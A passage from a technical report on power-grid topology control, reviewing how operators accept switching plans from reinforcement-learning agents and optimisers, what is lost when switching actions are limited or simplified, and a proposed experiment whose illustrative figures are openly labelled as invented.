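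NESO also singles out the automatic execution of 95% of switching actions as a feature of the best vendor software it examined. The software chooses from highly robust sets of actions, under rules that operators define. Operators who accept such a system mostly do so by agreeing on the rules in advance, and they no longer judge each action. This is one way to limit a program to approved actions, even if nobody has seen a particular combination before.

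According to NESO, best practice among TSOs is to introduce automation gradually as trust and familiarity grow, and to ask the control room early what it needs. In *EIP161*, a later presentation for NESO, Blackwell and Dytham (2026) warned that topology optimisation will give each operator far more options, and that today's graphs, tables and line diagrams do not suit some complex issues. They asked for research into displays that would let operators interpret the results.

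How easily operators can see what a proposal would change may matter as much as their attitudes. The engineer at PNNL lost time over place names, and two of the GridOptions users needed help only with the substation drawings, where an unfamiliar split looks different from a familiar one. Operators who cannot quickly see what a proposal would change have a good reason to refuse it, and they will refuse more often when the proposal is new.

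### Putting an agent's proposals in front of operators

None of these studies asked operators to judge switching actions proposed by a reinforcement-learning agent, but some of their findings should still apply. An operator who runs a contingency study on every idea, including their own, would run one on an agent's proposal. If an agent names busbars by number or recommends a drastic remedy too often, operators would probably treat it as they treated ACAT.

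The GridOptions results apply less well to reinforcement-learning agents. Operators using GridOptions choose from a reviewed shortlist and see several strategies side by side, with the line loadings for each. A typical reinforcement-learning agent picks one action at a time from a much larger set. If operators were reluctant to use such an agent, the cause might be the single recommendation, the unfamiliar topology or the missing loadings, and only a controlled comparison could separate these causes.

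TenneT is well placed to compare how operators respond to plans from reinforcement-learning agents and from the optimiser. El Manyari and colleagues have already trained agents on its historical data. These agents can choose from about 100,000 topologies, so many of their plans should be new to operators. If the agents and the optimiser cover the same part of the grid, TenneT could show both sets of plans side by side in the GridOptions display, with the same information about each plan but without saying which program produced it.

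If eight operators each judged 25 plans, they would provide 200 judgements. Two groups in the earlier test would need about that many if every judgement were independent. These judgements would not be independent, so TenneT would need either more plans or operators from other control rooms. As in the earlier test, some of the plans should break a limit that the display does not show.

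## What is lost when switching is limited or simplified

When operators refuse an unfamiliar split, the loss depends on what they use instead. If a familiar split relieves the line almost as well, they lose very little. If only the unfamiliar split works, the TSO has to pay for redispatch or run the grid closer to its limits.

Researchers have measured how much relief a program still achieves when it has fewer actions to choose from, may use only a few at once, or must keep one topology for longer, but nobody has measured the loss directly.

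### Smaller action sets on a test grid

The reinforcement-learning agent that Zetto and colleagues trained on the 14-substation grid could in principle choose from 405 switching actions. They compared three ways to shorten the list, each stricter than the one before:

| Actions left | What the rule removes |
|---|---|
| 203 | Mirror images, which only swap the two busbars |
| 142 | Also any arrangement that leaves a busbar in use with a single element or without a line |
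| 82 | Also any arrangement that leaves a busbar in use with only one line |

*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) explains the strictest rule by noting that if a busbar has two lines and one fails, the generators and customers on that busbar stay connected to the grid.

None of these rules depends on what operators know. Substation S, with its solar park, has 16 possible arrangements, not counting mirror images. The middle rule would leave 11 of them, and the strictest would leave 7. Those seven include the usual split and both of the unfamiliar splits that worked better. They also include two arrangements that cut G off from T, so even the strictest rule is only a rough safety filter.

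The agent learned fastest and most steadily with 203 actions, and the set of 82 did not perform best. Zetto and colleagues think the strict rules removed unusual arrangements that the agent needed when the grid was badly congested. Removing an action also removes every combination that contains it. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that the strictest rule cuts the number of topologies an agent can reach on this grid by a factor of about a million, to about 330,000.

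That explanation is plausible but untested. Zetto and colleagues published learning curves averaged over four runs but no survival figure for each set, and they did not check which missing actions mattered. The standard 14-substation benchmark also has no opponent that disconnects lines, so an agent benefits little from a rule meant to protect against line failures.

Van der Sar and colleagues published figures for each set, with slightly different counts. They tested a reinforcement-learning agent and a simple search program that tries every action and picks the one that gives the lowest loading. The table shows the share of time steps each survived. In the columns with attacks, an opponent disconnected lines, and the agent had trained against that opponent.

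| Actions | Search, no attacks | Agent, no attacks | Search, attacks | Agent, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100% | 85.7% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| 133 | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| 73 | 99.7% | 77.9% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 52.1% | 56.2% | 9.9% | 6.9% |

The search program needs no training, so its results better reflect what each set of actions can do. Going from 178 actions to 73 barely reduced its performance. The agent lost about eight points, but it did better with the 73 actions under other training settings, so part of that loss came from the training rather than the missing actions.

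The big drop came with the nine-action set, which an earlier research team had chosen because the actions led to "desirable" topologies, a term it did not define in its documentation. Nine actions are few enough for an operator to memorize, and they still kept the grid running more than twice as long as doing nothing, when it survived 20.9% of the steps. The set did slightly better than the others under attack, but no program completed an episode in those tests, so I would not give much weight to differences of a point or less.

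These rules are little help on larger grids. On the 36-substation grid, the strictest rule would still leave 65,985 of 66,810 actions. Designers working on that grid use a search to shorten the list instead, but van der Sar and colleagues warn that this can discard an action that is useful only in combination with another.

### One action, two actions or more

Such combinations also matter on real grids. Westerbeck and colleagues ran their genetic search, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, on one forecast hour from each of two European TSOs. They measured overload by taking each line's flow after the outage that loads it most and adding up the megawatts above the limits.

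They reported the best topology for each number of split substations and disconnected lines. From those figures we can work out what a cap on the number of measures would have cost, counting each split or disconnection as one measure:

| Most measures allowed | Overload at TSO 1 (MW) | Overload at TSO 2 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,269 | 2,637 |
| 1 | 1,269 | 1,416 |
| 2 | 163 | 918 |
| 3 | 160 | 909 |
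| 4 | 160 | 905 |

Allowing at most two switching actions would have lost almost none of the relief in either case, but allowing only one would have lost all of it at TSO 1, where the search found no single split or disconnection that passed its checks. Westerbeck and colleagues explain that two actions can help together even if each alone makes the situation worse.

If two switching actions help only when combined, an operator who tests actions one at a time in a contingency study would reject both. The pair would then stay unfamiliar, even if it is simple.

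At TSO 2, the best topology used two splits and two disconnections. Leaving out both splits added only 13 MW of overload, which Westerbeck and colleagues say barely exceeds typical forecast errors. They expect operators to prefer the simpler topology. But these results come from two single hours, and the same search gives very different results at other times. A split also counts as one measure here, even if it requires moving many lines between busbars.

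### Staying close to the reference topology

Some reinforcement-learning agents also do well without moving far from the reference topology. Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (*HUGO*, 2024) gave an agent on the 118-substation grid 500 whole topologies to aim for, in addition to its 2,030 single-substation actions. To find these topologies, they ran a search program and chose the ones in which it most often stopped switching.

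With this list, the agent's median survival rose from 988 to 1,232 steps out of 2,016. Of the 50 listed topologies it used most, 47 changed only one or two substations. A rule that returned the agent towards the reference topology in calm periods may have favoured such topologies. And 500 topologies are far more than an operator could know well, even if each is simple.

Penalties for complexity need not reduce performance either. When no lines failed, the agents that Lautenbacher and colleagues penalised for switching and for leaving the default topology survived 94.8% of an episode, compared with 82.7% for agents rewarded only for spare line capacity. The penalised agents also did better in the tests with line failures. Unlike a shorter list of actions, a penalty leaves every action available in an emergency.

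Groeneveld and colleagues used exact optimisation to calculate how different limits on switching would affect worst-case N-1 loading on a real day on the Dutch grid. The lowest achievable loading was about 80%, which required three open couplers and five topology changes, with the grid never in its reference topology. In their model, limiting plans to two open couplers or to a single change would have reduced the margin without causing an overload.

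Simple plans can be hard to find, though. Groeneveld and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search on the same day, with half an hour of computing time, and it found no plan below 100%. A TSO relying on that search might have wrongly concluded that simple switching could not solve the problem.

### From 76 switching actions to 10

Gardner and colleagues studied what happens when a person simplifies a plan that software has produced. Their editing tool works with an optimiser, not a reinforcement-learning agent. The optimiser picks one topology for each hour from a prepared list and sets redispatch at the same time.

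The user reviews the proposed topologies as substation drawings, with the power flows before and after switching. After any edits, they decide for each hour of the next run whether the optimiser must use a fixed topology, can choose from a selection, or can choose from the whole list. The software reuses most of its earlier calculations and redoes the slowest ones only for edited topologies, so the user can go through several rounds.

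The case study covered midnight to noon on one day in late December, using a 120-node test grid modelled on the German grid expected in 2037. The optimiser minimised the cost of redispatch and similar measures, plus an extra penalty for curtailing renewable generation. Allowing it to use switching actions lowered this total by 47.3%.

But the plan needed 76 switching actions within the 12 hours, and Gardner and colleagues did not expect operators to accept that much switching and checking. From hour 6 onwards, the plan kept alternating between topologies 28 and 46. These shared several splits, and there was no sign that generation was alternating in the same way, so the researchers suspected that either topology alone would be enough.

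They tested this by running the optimiser twice more, once with topology 28 fixed from hour 6 and once with topology 46. Neither run raised the objective by more than 0.5%. Topology 46 was slightly better, so they kept it for the rest of the morning.

They then used topology 46 in hour 5 as well, and extended topology 48 back to hour 1. Topology 48 had a different arrangement at one substation from the other topologies, so they changed it to match. The resulting topology, 48′, avoided moving three elements between busbars.

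| Hour | Original plan | Edited plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 48′ |
| 2–3 | 48 | 48′ |
| 4 | 46 | 46 |
| 5 | 35 | 46 |
| 6–12 | 28, 46, 28, 28, 46, 28, 46 | 46 throughout |
| Switching actions | 76 | 10 |

The edited plan needed 86.8% fewer switching actions than the original, and its objective was 0.2% worse. It therefore kept nearly all of the 47.3% reduction.

The loss was small partly because the original plan contained a lot of switching that achieved almost nothing. The optimiser tends to produce such plans, so a penalty for each switching action might have removed much of the back-and-forth switching without manual edits. Gardner and colleagues also let the optimiser adjust redispatch after the edits, so generators could make up for some of the relief lost by simplifying the topologies.

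An edit in one hour can also affect the cost in another. In hour 7, the cost fell sharply after the edits, even though that hour's topology had not changed. Power plants can change their output only so fast, so a change in one hour affects what they can do in the next. An operator who judged each edit only by the cost in the same hour could easily reject a good one.

Ten actions may still be too many. All ten fall between hours 3 and 4, at seven substations and on three branches, while operators rarely carry out more than two. The count also leaves out the switching needed to set up the first topology and return from the last. The study was a demonstration on a single morning and did not test whether working operators would have ordered the switching in the edited plan.

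### Simple is not the same as familiar

Topology 48′ is simpler to use than topology 48 because it requires less switching. However, it is also newer, since someone added it to the optimiser's list in a later edit, and an operator would still have just as much to check.

TenneT's experience with GridOptions, which uses search and optimisation, also suggests that simple actions can perform differently from familiar ones. Viebahn and colleagues report 10–20% reductions in line loading from strategies involving few changes and few substations. Such reductions would bring a line at 115% of its limit down to between 92% and 103.5%, so some overloads would disappear and others only shrink. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in several hours of the day.

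Viebahn and colleagues add that the tool's strategies significantly improved on those that operators often considered. If so, new strategies could have given operators relief without requiring them to accept very complicated ones. But the published account does not include the comparison, so we don't know how large the improvement was or whether the simplest strategies accounted for it.

At substation S, the usual split loads *c* to 106% of its limit, and the better one loads it to 81%. Both have one open coupler, so a rule that allows only one open coupler would still permit the better split. A rule that allows only the familiar split would leave the loading of *c* 25 percentage points higher. Familiar actions can also be complicated, like the isolation of part of the grid that Koster watched at TenneT, which needed a written switching sequence.

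Keeping to familiar actions may sacrifice little when many topologies perform about equally well. On the Dutch day that Groeneveld and colleagues studied, there were 164 million best plans and about 14 trillion more that were only slightly worse. Some of these may use only splits that operators already know, but the number of plans doesn't guarantee it, since all 164 million best plans could depend on the same unfamiliar split.

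TenneT could check this without training an agent. It would mark every topology operators had used before that day, then rerun the exact algorithm on those topologies alone. The difference in worst N-1 loading would show how much is lost that day by using only familiar topologies, at least for the limits in the model.

### The missing comparison

To measure this loss for reinforcement learning, researchers would need to train the same agent twice, once with only the actions operators have used in the past and once with the full set. None of the studies above did this. The closest is *HUGO*, whose 2,030 actions included 30 selected by experts at RTE. Every trained agent in that study had all 2,030, so the results don't show what the 30 contributed or how well an agent would have done with them alone. The experts also chose those 30 for a fictional grid, so they aren't a record of what operators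 have done.

A TSO would have to supply the historical actions from its switching logs. The list of these familiar actions should contain whole topologies, not single splits, and record the conditions in which operators used each one. The log must end before the test days begin, or the list would include solutions operators found on those days.

Both agents would need the same reward, inputs and number of training runs. The researchers should tune each agent's training settings separately, given how much those settings affected the results for van der Sar and colleagues. They would then test both agents on the same days, check the proposed topologies for N-1 security and against the limits that a flow calculation misses, and calculate the redispatch still needed.

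The result would be easier to interpret if a search program also ran on the same lists, to separate what the actions can achieve from what the agent has learned. A third list, as long as the operators' list but chosen by a search on earlier days, would help separate the effect of having few topologies from the effect of having familiar ones.

The figures below are invented. They give the remaining redispatch cost, with the cost without any switching set at 100.

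| Topologies allowed | Search program | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Used by operators before | 70 | 73 |
| Same number, chosen by search | 62 | 65 |
| Full set | 60 | 71 |

With these figures, comparing the two agents in the original experiment would give an estimated loss from familiarity of only 2 points. Using the search program would give 10. The estimates differ because the agent has not learned to use the full set well. A list of the same length but with different topologies would recover 8 of those 10 points, so the TSO would do best to replace some of the topologies on the list and keep its length the same.

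The researchers would also have to decide how many times operators must have used a topology before it counts as familiar. They could repeat the comparison with thresholds of one, five and twenty uses. If the cost rose sharply when the threshold went from one use to five, the most valuable topologies would be those that operators had tried only a few times, and a TSO could train operators on these first.
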